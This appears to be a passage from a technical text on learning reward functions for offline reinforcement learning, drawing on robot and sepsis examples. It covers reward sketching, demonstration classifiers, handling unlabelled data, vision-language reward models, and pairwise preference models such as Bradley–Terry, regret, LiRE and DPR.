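Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, introduced reward sketching, which is faster than scoring a video frame by frame. A person moves back and forth through a robot video and draws a curve beneath it, from 0 to 1, showing how close the robot is to finishing the task. The person draws the curve in a green zone at the top of the scale for frames in which the robot has reached the goal. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute.

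Different people drew curves of different heights. They largely agreed on which moments in a video were better, but not on the overall scale. One person might put the grasp at 0.3 and the lift at 0.6, while another puts them at 0.5 and 0.8. Regression would treat that gap as a real difference between the two episodes. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model mainly to get the order right. If the sketch rates frame $q$ more than 0.2 above frame $t$ in the same episode, the loss is

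$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\; r_\theta(x_t) - r_\theta(x_q) + 0.1\},$$

which is zero once the model puts $q$ at least 0.1 higher. A second loss, with ten times the weight, pushes the reward above 0.9 for frames that the sketch marks as successful and below 0.7 for all others. The ranking loss never compares frames from two different episodes, so only the success threshold ties them to a common scale.

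The researchers had more than 400 hours of video of a robot arm, including episodes produced by human operators, trained policies and a script of random movements. For each of three tasks, people sketched 585 to 1,201 episodes, roughly 2 to 3 per cent of the relevant dataset, and the reward model scored the rest. The final policies lifted a green block in 80 per cent of standard tests and stacked it on a red one in 60 per cent. With green objects that the robot had never seen, the success rates were 50 and 40 per cent. Each kind of test used only ten starting positions, so these percentages are rough. In a larger test, the robot lifted a cloth in 74 per cent of 50 attempts.

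Much of this success depended on recordings made for other tasks. When the researchers trained the lifting and stacking policies each on recordings of its own task alone, almost every test failed. Rewards recorded for the original tasks would not have helped, because the old recordings needed rewards for a new task.

Policies trained in the early rounds often exploited "delusions", the researchers' term for high rewards given to unwanted behaviour. A person sketched rewards for some of these episodes, and the researchers retrained the reward model on the larger dataset. Each task usually took two or three rounds. Policy training was offline in every round, but finding the delusions required running the policy on the robot, and a hospital could not run a sepsis policy on patients to find its delusions.

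### A few demonstrations among many recordings

A *demonstration*, a recording that shows the task done well, can replace the sketches. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, trained a classifier to distinguish states in a small set of demonstrations, $\mathcal{D}_E$, from states in a large unlabelled set, $\mathcal{D}_U$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_E}\big[-\log R(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_U}\big[-\log(1-R(s))\big].$$

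The classifier's output $R(s)$ then serves as the reward. Their method is called ORIL, short for offline reinforced imitation learning.

Some unlabelled recordings also show successes, but the loss treats them as failures. In the tests with a simulated robot arm, about a quarter of the 8,000 episodes for each task succeeded, but only about one success in 16 became a demonstration. A classifier that minimised the loss perfectly would recognise the demonstrations and reject all the other successes.

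Żołna and colleagues tried two remedies. *Positive-unlabelled learning* estimates the loss on real failures by reweighting the losses on the demonstrations and the unlabelled recordings. The other, TRAIL, stops the classifier from telling the two sets apart by their first ten frames, when the robot has not yet done anything meaningful. This keeps it from relying on irrelevant details such as the look of the scene. They also trained the classifier on only half of the unlabelled data, so that it would not memorise which set each recording came from.

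On the four robot-arm tasks, ORIL's returns were 20 to 100 per cent higher than those of policies that copied recorded actions. In a sliding task, for example, ORIL's return was 214, compared with 181 for copying the demonstrations and 103 for copying all the recorded actions. Training on the true reward gave 312. Giving every demonstration step a reward of 1 and every other step 0, with no classifier, gave only 58.

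ORIL was also less affected by poor data. Doubling a walking dataset with episodes from bad policies barely changed ORIL's score (829 before, 836 after), but lowered the score for copying everything from 396 to 248. However, ORIL's score on a humanoid running task fell by 27 per cent.

*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by many of the same researchers, compares success marks for whole episodes with marks for single steps. A successful episode contains at least one successful step, but the episode's mark does not show which steps succeeded. Success usually comes late, so one method labels the steps of each demonstration 0 up to a chosen time and 1 afterwards. It splits the data in half, trains a classifier on each half and uses each classifier's predictions as new labels for the other half. Repeating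 this several times makes the labels depend less on the initial choice of time.

With 181 to 371 successful episodes per task, this came close to the performance of policies trained on the true reward. A classifier trained on step-by-step marks for only 16 to 47 episodes also came close, if it treated all unlabelled steps as failures. Without those unlabelled steps, even eight times as many marked episodes seldom gave equally good policies. Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that step-by-step marks are unnecessary with 200 to 300 demonstrations but can help with 20 to 50.

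These numbers are optimistic for two reasons. First, the marks came from the simulator's true reward, so they contained no human error. Second, the offline algorithm trained the policy by selectively copying recorded actions, and used the reward only to decide which ones to copy. D4PG, which does not copy actions, reached reasonable scores on two tasks with the true reward but failed on all four with a learned one.

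### Using trajectories that nobody labelled

A reward model is not always the best way to use unlabelled trajectories. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, zero. The false zeros bias the algorithm against good actions in the unlabelled data, but those data also show what actions lead to, and the benefit of this information can outweigh the bias.

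Giving unlabelled trajectories a reward of zero works most clearly when the labelled trajectories are a random sample of the whole dataset. If one trajectory in ten has labels and the rest get zeros, the average reward for each action in each state falls to about a tenth of its true value. Dividing every reward by ten does not change which policy is best. Zeros can also work when the unlabelled behaviour is poor, or when the task is long and there are far more unlabelled data than labelled. In the theory, the error from having too little data grows with the square of the task's length, while the bias from the zeros grows only in proportion to the length.

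Giving unlabelled data zero reward hurt performance when the labelled behaviour was mediocre and the unlabelled behaviour was random. In tests with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, training on 10,000 labelled steps alone gave a score of 28.7. Adding a million random steps with zero reward lowered it to 9.9. Yu and colleagues largely avoided this by adding only the unlabelled steps with high estimated value, which raised the score to 33.2.

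Setting the missing rewards to zero avoids a risk that comes with predicting them, even though prediction seems more sensible. If zero is the lowest possible reward, a wrong zero can never make an action look better than it is. A reward model overestimates some rewards and underestimates others, and policy training favors the actions with overestimated rewards. In one maze task, the score was 82.7 with zeros and 0 with predicted rewards.

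Hu and colleagues found a middle way, which they call Provable Data Sharing. They train ten reward models on the same labels from different starting points. Where the models disagree, the labels probably say little about that state and action. The method therefore takes the average prediction $\mu$, subtracts a multiple $k$ of the standard deviation $\sigma$, and replaces negative results with zero:

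$$\hat r(s,a) = \max\{\mu(s,a) - k\,\sigma(s,a),\; 0\}.$$

With $k = 2$, an action with an average prediction of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.4, while one with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets zero. If $k$ is zero, the reward is just the average prediction, and if $k$ is very large, every uncertain reward becomes zero. In practice, the method starts from the lowest of the ten predictions rather than their average, and increases $k$ when the unlabelled data seem to have lower rewards than the labelled data.

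For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Hu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one. Leaving out smaller factors, it has the form

$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; \frac{A}{\sqrt{N_0C_0 + N_1C_1}} + \frac{B}{\sqrt{N_0C_0}}.$$

$N_0$ and $N_1$ are the amounts of labelled and unlabelled data, $C_0$ and $C_1$ measure how well each covers the best policy, and $A$ and $B$ depend on the problem. Unlabelled data reduce only the first term. For example, unlabelled records of another 20,000 sepsis patients would give more information about what the drugs do, but not about which results are better.

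The table gives scores from their tests on Hopper and on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. Each test used 50,000 labelled steps, plus 100,000 unlabelled steps in the rows that mix random and expert data and 400,000 in the other rows.

| Robot | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Zero reward | Predicted reward | Prediction with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Random | Expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 |
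| Hopper | Expert | Random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 |
| Hopper | Medium | Medium | 57.3 | 68.9 | 77.8 |
| Walker2d | Random | Expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 |
| Walker2d | Expert | Random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 |
| Walker2d | Medium | Medium | 75.3 | 70.9 | 80.1 |

Plain prediction did well when the unlabelled behaviour was better than the labelled, and zeros did comparatively well when it was worse. The penalty is a sensible default when it is unclear which behaviour is better, though zeros beat it in the second row.

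The first row conflicts with the earlier study. Yu and colleagues also combined random labelled data with expert unlabelled data on Hopper, but giving the unlabelled data zero reward scored 95.9. The proportions may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues had 100 unlabelled steps for every labelled one, so expert behaviour dominated the dataset. Hu and colleagues had only two unlabelled steps for every labelled one, and the random steps were the only ones with any reward. The two groups also used different offline algorithms.

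The scores also do not measure how accurate the rewards were. In the first row, a policy trained on the true rewards scored 40.1, less than half the score of the policy with penalised predictions. This fits Shin and colleagues' finding that standard offline datasets can yield good policies even when the rewards are wrong.

### General reward models for robots

The reward models of 2019 and 2020 each served one task. Newer ones take a video and a written instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", and estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. Most start from a vision-language model, a network trained on large amounts of images and text. *Dream2Reward* (2026) lists five recent examples, which differ mainly in whether they learn from progress scores, comparisons or artificial failures. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) surveys the subject.

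Many of the training labels take almost no work to produce because they are based on when a frame occurs in a recording. If the recording shows a success, a frame halfway through gets a progress score of 0.5 and the last frame gets 1. *Large Reward Models* (2026) takes 11 evenly spaced frames from each successful video, drawn from 24 sources, and labels later frames as further along. This assumes steady progress towards a successful end. The assumption fails when a robot pauses, since its labelled progress still rises, and it may fail for hospital patients, who may die or get worse before recovering.

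Clock labels also leave the model with few examples of failure. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made artificial failures from successful videos. For instance, they took a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot and changed the instruction to cleaning the pot. They also cut videos short to show partial progress. Adding real robot trials that people had scored gave them 45,072 training examples, rated from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect).

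They then tested 22 models on 2,831 examples that people had checked. Their own 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest average error, at 0.665 of a point, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, had an error of 0.906. These models were available around the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better. Without the artificial failures, the error of their smaller 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

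Lee and colleagues checked whether this accuracy was enough by training a real robot on two tasks with rewards from different sources and testing each policy 20 times.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Training with the learned reward produced most of the improvement that training with a person's judgements did. The policies were trained on the robot, so the experiment does not show how well the same rewards would work offline. In separate simulations, policies improved faster with learned progress scores than with learned success labels, and scores with five levels worked about as well as continuous ones.

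*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest dataset in this group, with over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. Many are failed attempts, which are hard to score because progress can rise and fall, so the researchers trained the model to rank them below successes at the same task instead of scoring them. The model also learned from progress labels based on elapsed time and from success labels.

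In their tests, a version trained only on clock labels tracked progress well in successful videos but was poor at detecting when an attempt had gone wrong. Its predicted progress had a correlation of 0.93 with time in successful videos. But when it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, its agreement with the correct order was only 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding comparisons raised this agreement to 0.54, and including the failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

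Liang and colleagues also ran an offline test on a type of real robot that was not in the training data. They mixed expert and clumsy demonstrations of two tasks, scored them with the reward model, and trained policies on them without any practice on the robot. On average, the success rate was 2.4 times that of the best alternative. Rewards from the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model did about as well as a single reward for success, partly because RoboReward often gave clumsy attempts high scores.

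### Where labels and reward models fall short

A reward model trained on sketches of lifting cannot score stacking, so each new task needs new labels. General models reduce this need, but their accuracy varies. One RoboReward model had an average error of 0.665, but its error was 1.394 on videos of one two-armed robot. Someone with a new robot would therefore need to label some of its recordings to check whether the rewards can be trusted. Liang and colleagues found that further training on 11,000 recordings of failures and corrections raised their model's ranking score from 0.44 to 0.80.

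Success labels also don't record how the robot did the task. A classifier trained on whether the block is in the box gives the same reward to a careful placement and to one that knocks over everything nearby. Survival labels for sepsis patients have the same limitation. Progress scores contain more detail but do not suit every task. Cabi and colleagues point out that sketching is difficult when speed matters or when the movement repeats, as in steady walking, where no moment is closer to completion than another.

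A reward model's most damaging errors are high rewards for failures. When Liang and colleagues let a robot practise with rewards from RoboReward, the model often assigned the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object. The attempt then ended early and the policy learned to repeat the mistake. Missing a success does less harm because it only slows learning. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) similarly argues that a reward model needs high precision, meaning that most of the attempts it labels as successes are correctly labelled. That study counts an attempt as successful only if Robometer gives it a success probability of at least 0.85.

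A high threshold does not help when the model is confidently wrong about something unfamiliar. Disagreement among the ten reward models in Provable Data Sharing can reveal uncertainty, but all ten learn from the same labels. If every labelled success shows the gripper above the box, all ten may reward that position even when the gripper is empty. The penalty would then be small because the models would largely agree.

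## Learning a reward from pairwise preferences

The people who sketched rewards for robot videos drew curves of different heights but largely agreed on which moments were better. In pairwise comparison, a person only has to pick the better of two segments, and a reward model learns from these choices. Some methods, including the one in *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023), skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

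### From a choice to a loss

The reward model $r_\theta$ gives each segment a predicted return $R_\theta(\tau)$, the sum of its predicted rewards. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two returns into the probability that a person prefers the first segment:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_1)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_1)} + e^{R_\theta(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_\theta(\tau_1)-R_\theta(\tau_2))}}.$$

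The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in returns. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, and returns of 2 and 1 give 0.73. The model therefore assumes that people pick the worse segment less often as the difference in returns grows.

With $o = 1$ if the person prefers $\tau_1$ and 0 otherwise, training reduces the same cross-entropy loss as for success marks:

$$L = -\sum_{(\tau_1,\tau_2,o)} \big[\,o\log P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2) + (1-o)\log P(\tau_2\succ\tau_1)\big].$$

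With returns of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the first segment and 1.31 if the person chooses the second. The less expected choice also changes the model more, because the slope of the loss with respect to the difference in returns has magnitude 0.73, compared with 0.27 for the expected choice. The gradient of the loss is the same for the reward at every step in a segment, so, as with outcome labels, the model needs other segments to distinguish good steps from bad ones.

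Some changes to the rewards alter these probabilities and others do not:

| Change to the rewards | Returns | Probability of preferring the first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 1 | 0.73 |
| Double every reward | 4 and 2 | 0.88 |
| Add 5 to every step, with three steps in each segment | 17 and 16 | 0.73 |
| Add 5 to every step, with four steps in the first segment and three in the second | 22 and 16 | 0.998 |

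### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons between equally long segments cannot determine the level of the reward, because adding a constant to every step leaves the difference in returns unchanged. The constant is harmless if every run has the same length, since every policy then gains the same amount, but it can change which policy is best if runs end at different times. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step turns the loss into a gain of 1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. Stays in intensive care also vary in length, so a reward that is too high at every step would favour keeping patients there.

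Comparisons may also fail to show how a return divides among the steps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much of this uncertainty would remain with unlimited comparisons from people whose mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If people can compare any two segments, including segments of different lengths, their choices determine the reward of every step that can occur. If they compare only complete trajectories, reward can still move between steps, but only through potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

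A fixed dataset contains only some of the possible trajectories, so it can leave a more harmful uncertainty about how much each decision contributes to the return. Suppose every recorded patient who received extra fluid early also received vasopressors later. Comparisons would then show only the combined value of the two decisions. The predicted return of a new policy that gave one treatment without the other would depend on how the reward model happened to divide that value between them.

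The scale of the learned reward depends on an assumption about noise in people's choices. A more general version of the model multiplies the difference in returns by a number $\beta$, which describes how consistently people choose the better segment. Doubling the rewards raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88 if $\beta$ stays at 1, but doubling the rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability the same, so the frequency of people's choices can't determine the scale by itself. Researchers usually set $\beta$ to 1. The value chosen for $\beta$ does not affect which policy has the highest return, but it matters when an algorithm weighs the learned reward against something else, such as a fixed penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour.

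People who never made mistakes when comparing outcomes would reveal less about the reward. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action, which always gives 0, and a risky one, which is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The risky action is better on average if the win is worth 11, but worse if it is worth 9. Someone who compares the outcomes without error ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so the comparisons cannot show which action to take.

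If people's mistakes followed the Bradley–Terry model, their choices would distinguish a win worth 9 from a win worth 11, but only over a huge number of comparisons. With $\beta = 1$, people would choose the safe result over the win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the win were worth 9, and about once in 60,000 if it were worth 11. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

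Strong preferences cause a related problem, which *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) analyses. Suppose people prefer A to B 99 per cent of the time and C to B 99 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that they like A and C equally. If the first figure is 99.9 per cent instead, a difference few datasets could detect, the model implies that they prefer A to C 91 per cent of the time.

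For a medical reward, doctors can easily rank full recovery above lasting organ damage, and organ damage above death. But deciding how much risk of death to accept to prevent organ damage also requires knowing how much better each outcome is than the next, which the ranking doesn't show.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that most sources of reward data are enough to find the best policy in a fixed environment, though error-free comparisons are a notable exception. Finding the best policy for a new environment is harder. Comparisons don't determine the reward for steps that could not happen in the original environment, which can cause trouble if a policy moves from a simulator to a real robot. Expert demonstrations can leave much more of the reward undetermined. If the reward depends on the next state, the reward learned from demonstrations may be arbitrary wherever the two environments behave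 differently.

### Whether people compare summed rewards

The Bradley–Terry formula needs some measure of how good each segment is, and nearly all methods use summed reward. Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge this way. Suppose a van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. In one segment it takes two steps towards the destination, and in the other, two steps away. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split, although most people would prefer the first. In another example, a car speeding towards a wall has a higher summed reward than one that escapes a crash with a scrape, because the first car hasn't hit anything yet.

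Their alternative is *regret*, which measures how far the choices in a segment fall short of the best possible ones. If $V^*(s)$ is the highest return still achievable from state $s$, and actions have certain results, then

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R(\tau) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big].$$

The van that moves towards its destination has a regret of 0, and the one that moves away has a regret of 4, because it has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. If minus the regret replaces the return, the logistic function gives a 98 per cent probability of preferring the first segment. When results depend on chance, regret is based on the average result of each action, so buying a lottery ticket remains a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

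Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by asking participants recruited online to judge short trips by a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van lost 1 point for each step on ordinary road and 2 for each step on brick. It also gained 1 for passing a coin, lost 1 for passing a roadblock, gained 50 for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants learned these values as sums of money and drove the van themselves, then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 participants remained.

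The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.62 for summed reward, 0.57 for regret and 0.69 for a coin toss. Regret was the better predictor, but neither was very accurate. A loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving each choice people made a probability of about 0.57, and a loss of 0.62 to about 0.54. Even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position.

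The advantage of assuming regret was largest with little data. Reward functions learned under that assumption led to near-optimal policies more often with about 18 to 90 preferences, while those learned under either assumption always did with about 180 or more. The researchers had collected some of the pairs to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, it did worse than a policy of random moves.

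These results come from one small game with a known reward. Using regret assumes that people can recognise the best decision, which may be hard even for a specialist looking at a complicated patient. The algorithm also has to estimate $V^*$ for each candidate reward function while it is still learning the reward.

A reward model that assumes summed reward when people actually judge by regret may still lead to a good policy. Under certain results and no discounting, each step's contribution to minus the regret is

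$$r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the mistake of treating a learned optimal advantage as a reward. The optimal advantage is the true reward plus potential shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential, so it has the same best policy. The uncertain level of the learned reward is still a danger, because the optimal advantage is never above zero, but if the learned values are slightly too high, an agent can earn reward by prolonging a run.

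### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can try to make people's choices fit the preference model instead of changing the model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game. They showed participants each segment's summed reward or regret, taught them to calculate one of these measures, or changed the question. A control group in each experiment received no such guidance.

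| Change | Choices closer to summed reward | Choices closer to regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the measure beside each segment | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the measure in the same game | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the measure in one game and testing in another | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

Showing people the measure isn't possible in practice because calculating it requires the true reward. Teaching people to use the measure is possible, but training in regret did not carry over to a second game, in which a spaceship had to reach the Earth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning new rules tired the participants. The control group's choices in that game also already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

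Choices that fit the model better did not always produce better reward functions. After people learned to judge by summed reward in the original game, their preferences led to near-optimal policies less often than the control group's did. The researchers attribute this to the limits on what summed-reward comparisons can determine. The groups were also small, with 39 to 43 participants each for the first method and 9 or 10 for the others.

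### Preferences that one reward cannot represent

Models based on summed reward and on regret both assume that people are trying to maximise something and make random mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that many human errors are systematic. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, misjudge small probabilities and choose differently depending on how the options are worded. More data will not average out such errors. A model could try to learn people's biases along with their preferences, but without further assumptions the same choices could come from someone with the opposite preferences who consistently picks what they like least.

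Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some preferences do not fit a sum of step-by-step rewards. The value of keeping a promise depends on having made one, so the state would have to record the promise. Two options may also be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Their example is a choice between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a secure one without political freedom. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one would decide the choice, but many people would still hesitate.

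They accept that reward functions are useful because they are compact. Their objection is weaker for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another, such as putting a block in a box. Intensive care is a harder case because the patient's survival, later quality of life and wishes may conflict.

Preferences can also form a cycle. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can match all three choices, because A would need a higher return than itself. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons. It also describes how pooling people's answers can hide disagreement. If half of the doctors always prefer treatment A and the other half always prefer B, the pooled answers are evenly split, as they would be if every doctor were indifferent. The paper cites a proof that comparisons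 of two options cannot in general reveal the mix of views behind the answers, and that rankings of three or more are needed.

### Reward models that use more of each comparison

*Preference Transformer* (2023) relaxes two parts of the usual model. It lets a step's reward depend on what happened earlier in the segment, and it lets some steps count more than others. As *PEARL* (2023) sets out, the ordinary sum becomes

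$$R_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t w_t\, r_\theta(s_0,a_0,\ldots,s_t,a_t).$$

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, calculates the weights $w_t$ from the whole segment. If a robot drops a block during a segment, that moment can get a large weight while the uneventful steps get small ones. *Preference Transformer* reports significantly better results than earlier reward models on offline tests of navigation, walking and robot manipulation, and finds that the weights are larger at events critical to people's decisions.

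Preference Transformer's gains did not carry over to later tests. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) built new datasets for eight simulated robot tasks because policies can do well on older datasets even with wrong rewards. With 500 comparisons, the average success rate was 41 per cent for Preference Transformer and 40 per cent for an ordinary network. Preference Transformer did much better at pulling a lever (82 against 51 per cent) but much worse at a sweeping task (43 against 80 per cent).

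LiRE, a method from Choi and colleagues, arranges segments in ranked lists. A person compares each new segment with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until its place is clear. Segments the person considers equal share a place. Ranking 16 segments this way takes at most 49 comparisons and labels all 120 possible pairs. In the experiments, each comparison yielded 11 labelled pairs on average. The drawback is less variety, since 100 comparisons covered about 47 different segments instead of the 200 that separate pairs would cover.

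LiRE also replaces the exponential in the Bradley–Terry formula with the return itself:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2) = \frac{R_\theta(\tau_1)}{R_\theta(\tau_1)+R_\theta(\tau_2)},$$

where every predicted reward is positive. Returns of 2 and 1 now give 0.67. Doubling the rewards leaves this unchanged, but adding a constant does not, so the formula reverses which of the two changes comparisons can detect. It also makes the learned reward distinguish more sharply between good and very good segments.

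The table shows percentage success rates for policies trained with 500 comparisons. Each change helped on its own, and on most of these tasks the combination did much better than either.

| Training data and formula | Pressing a button | Closing a box | Turning a dial | Pulling a lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, exponential | 9.6 | 10.3 | 50.2 | 50.5 |
| Ranked lists, exponential | 12.9 | 22.7 | 65.9 | 57.9 |
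| Separate pairs, linear | 36.9 | 11.3 | 77.3 | 70.2 |
| Ranked lists, linear (LiRE) | 67.2 | 51.5 | 79.1 | 95.7 |
| True reward, no comparisons | 88.3 | 93.4 | 75.4 | 98.5 |

The labels in these tests came from the simulator's true reward. Choi and colleagues also tried 200 human comparisons per method on a new version of the button task. With the linear formula, the success rate was 91 per cent using ranked lists and 43 per cent using separate pairs. This is encouraging, but one of the researchers made all the judgements. The method also needs preferences without cycles, and several people cannot easily build one list at the same time because each question depends on earlier answers.

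A third approach, *DPR* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses a diffusion model as the reward model instead of comparing returns. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove random noise from data. *DPR* adds noise to the state and action recorded at a step and measures how accurately the network identifies that noise. Training makes the network accurate on steps from preferred segments and inaccurate on steps from rejected ones, and steps on which it is more accurate receive higher rewards.

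This treats every step in a rejected segment as bad, even if the segment would have won most other comparisons. A second version, C-DPR, therefore runs the network once with a signal for "preferred" and once with a signal for "rejected". The reward depends on which signal makes the network more accurate. Pang and colleagues tested both versions with human labels on nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots. The table gives average scores for three offline algorithms, where 100 is expert performance.

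| Offline algorithm | Ordinary network | Transformer | DPR | C-DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 52.4 | 57.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| IQL | 72.7 | 71.5 | 78.8 | 79.3 |
| TD3BC | 45.9 | 51.8 | 79.5 | 81.1 |

The gains are large for two of the algorithms but hard to interpret. An earlier study reported 71.8 for the transformer with TD3BC, 20 points more than Pang and colleagues obtained when they ran it themselves. Higher scores on these older datasets also do not necessarily mean a more accurate reward, since on some datasets the diffusion rewards lead to higher scores than the original reward function. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear why their method outperforms the Bradley–Terry model.

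### Ties, mistakes and misleading patterns

When people consider two segments equally good, most methods set $o$ to 0.5. The loss is then lowest when the two predicted returns are equal. A "can't tell" answer is different because it may mean that a video doesn't show enough, and Knox and colleagues discarded such answers. Ties also contain less information about order. When Choi and colleagues made their simulated judge call more pairs equal, the advantage of ranked lists shrank, and on the button task it eventually disappeared.

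Careless answers are a problem for the Bradley–Terry model because it assigns almost no probability to mistakes on easy comparisons. If the returns differ by 6 and a person picks the worse segment, the loss is about 6, nearly 20 times the loss for the expected choice in the first example. Christiano and colleagues limited this effect by assuming people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. The probability of either choice then never falls below 0.05, and the loss from a single comparison never exceeds 3.

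Ranked lists also worked well when some answers were wrong. Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30 per cent of the simulated answers. On the lever task, when both methods used the linear formula, LiRE with 30 per cent of answers reversed still did better than separate pairs with none reversed.

A reward model can also predict new comparisons accurately and still lead to a poor policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2023) studied models that had this problem because they had learned from features that were correlated with good behaviour but did not make it good. Irrelevant features in the data, labelling mistakes and missing information about the state all made this more likely. Policies trained on these rewards tended to reach unfamiliar situations where the predicted reward was high and the true reward was low.

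Hospital records could easily produce this kind of causal confusion. Doctors give more vasopressors to sicker patients, whose stays usually go worse. A reward model might therefore learn to penalise vasopressors and still predict doctors' preferences accurately on other stays from the same hospital, where the pattern also holds. Pessimism can limit how far a policy moves from the treatment in the records, but the penalty would still push the policy towards giving too little vasopressor.

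### Choosing what people compare

Researchers also have to choose the segment length. A single step gives people little context, and Knox and colleagues point out that one-step comparisons provide no information about the discount factor. Longer segments show more of the consequences, but each label then covers more decisions. The returns of longer segments can also differ more, which pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 or 1.

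People comparing trajectories on video can't judge details that the video hides, such as force, but showing them every measurement can overwhelm them. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) describe each trajectory by a few totals, such as the number of critical cases and the strictness of lockdown in a pandemic. They let the two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two totals, expecting this to make the comparison easier. Their tests used labels from a known reward function or a language model, so the tests don't show whether people find the comparison easier.

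The instructions can also change people's answers. In the delivery game, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards summed reward. When the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the points earned and the van's final position, but the question significantly moved choices towards regret instead. Earlier research cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people who believe their answers will train a system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a particular norm.

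For the sepsis records, a researcher could ask doctors which of two patients ended up better or which received better care. A very sick patient may die despite the best care, so the two questions could produce opposite labels for the same pair.

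## How much a comparison tells compared with a numerical label

A doctor who reviews sepsis records could score every treatment decision, grade each stay as a whole, or say which of two stays went better. The table compares these labels for trajectories of $H$ steps. The last row shows how many trajectories an offline algorithm needs, in the worst case, to learn a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's, if every step's reward lies between 0 and 1. That row leaves out constants and differences in coverage.

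| | Per-step label | Outcome label | Preference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Scores every step | Scores or marks the whole trajectory | Picks the better of two trajectories |
| What the learner observes | $H$ numbers per trajectory | One number per trajectory | One choice per pair |
| What stays unidentified | Rewards of steps missing from the data | Also how the total divides between decisions that always occur together | Also the level of the reward, and its scale if people's consistency is unknown |
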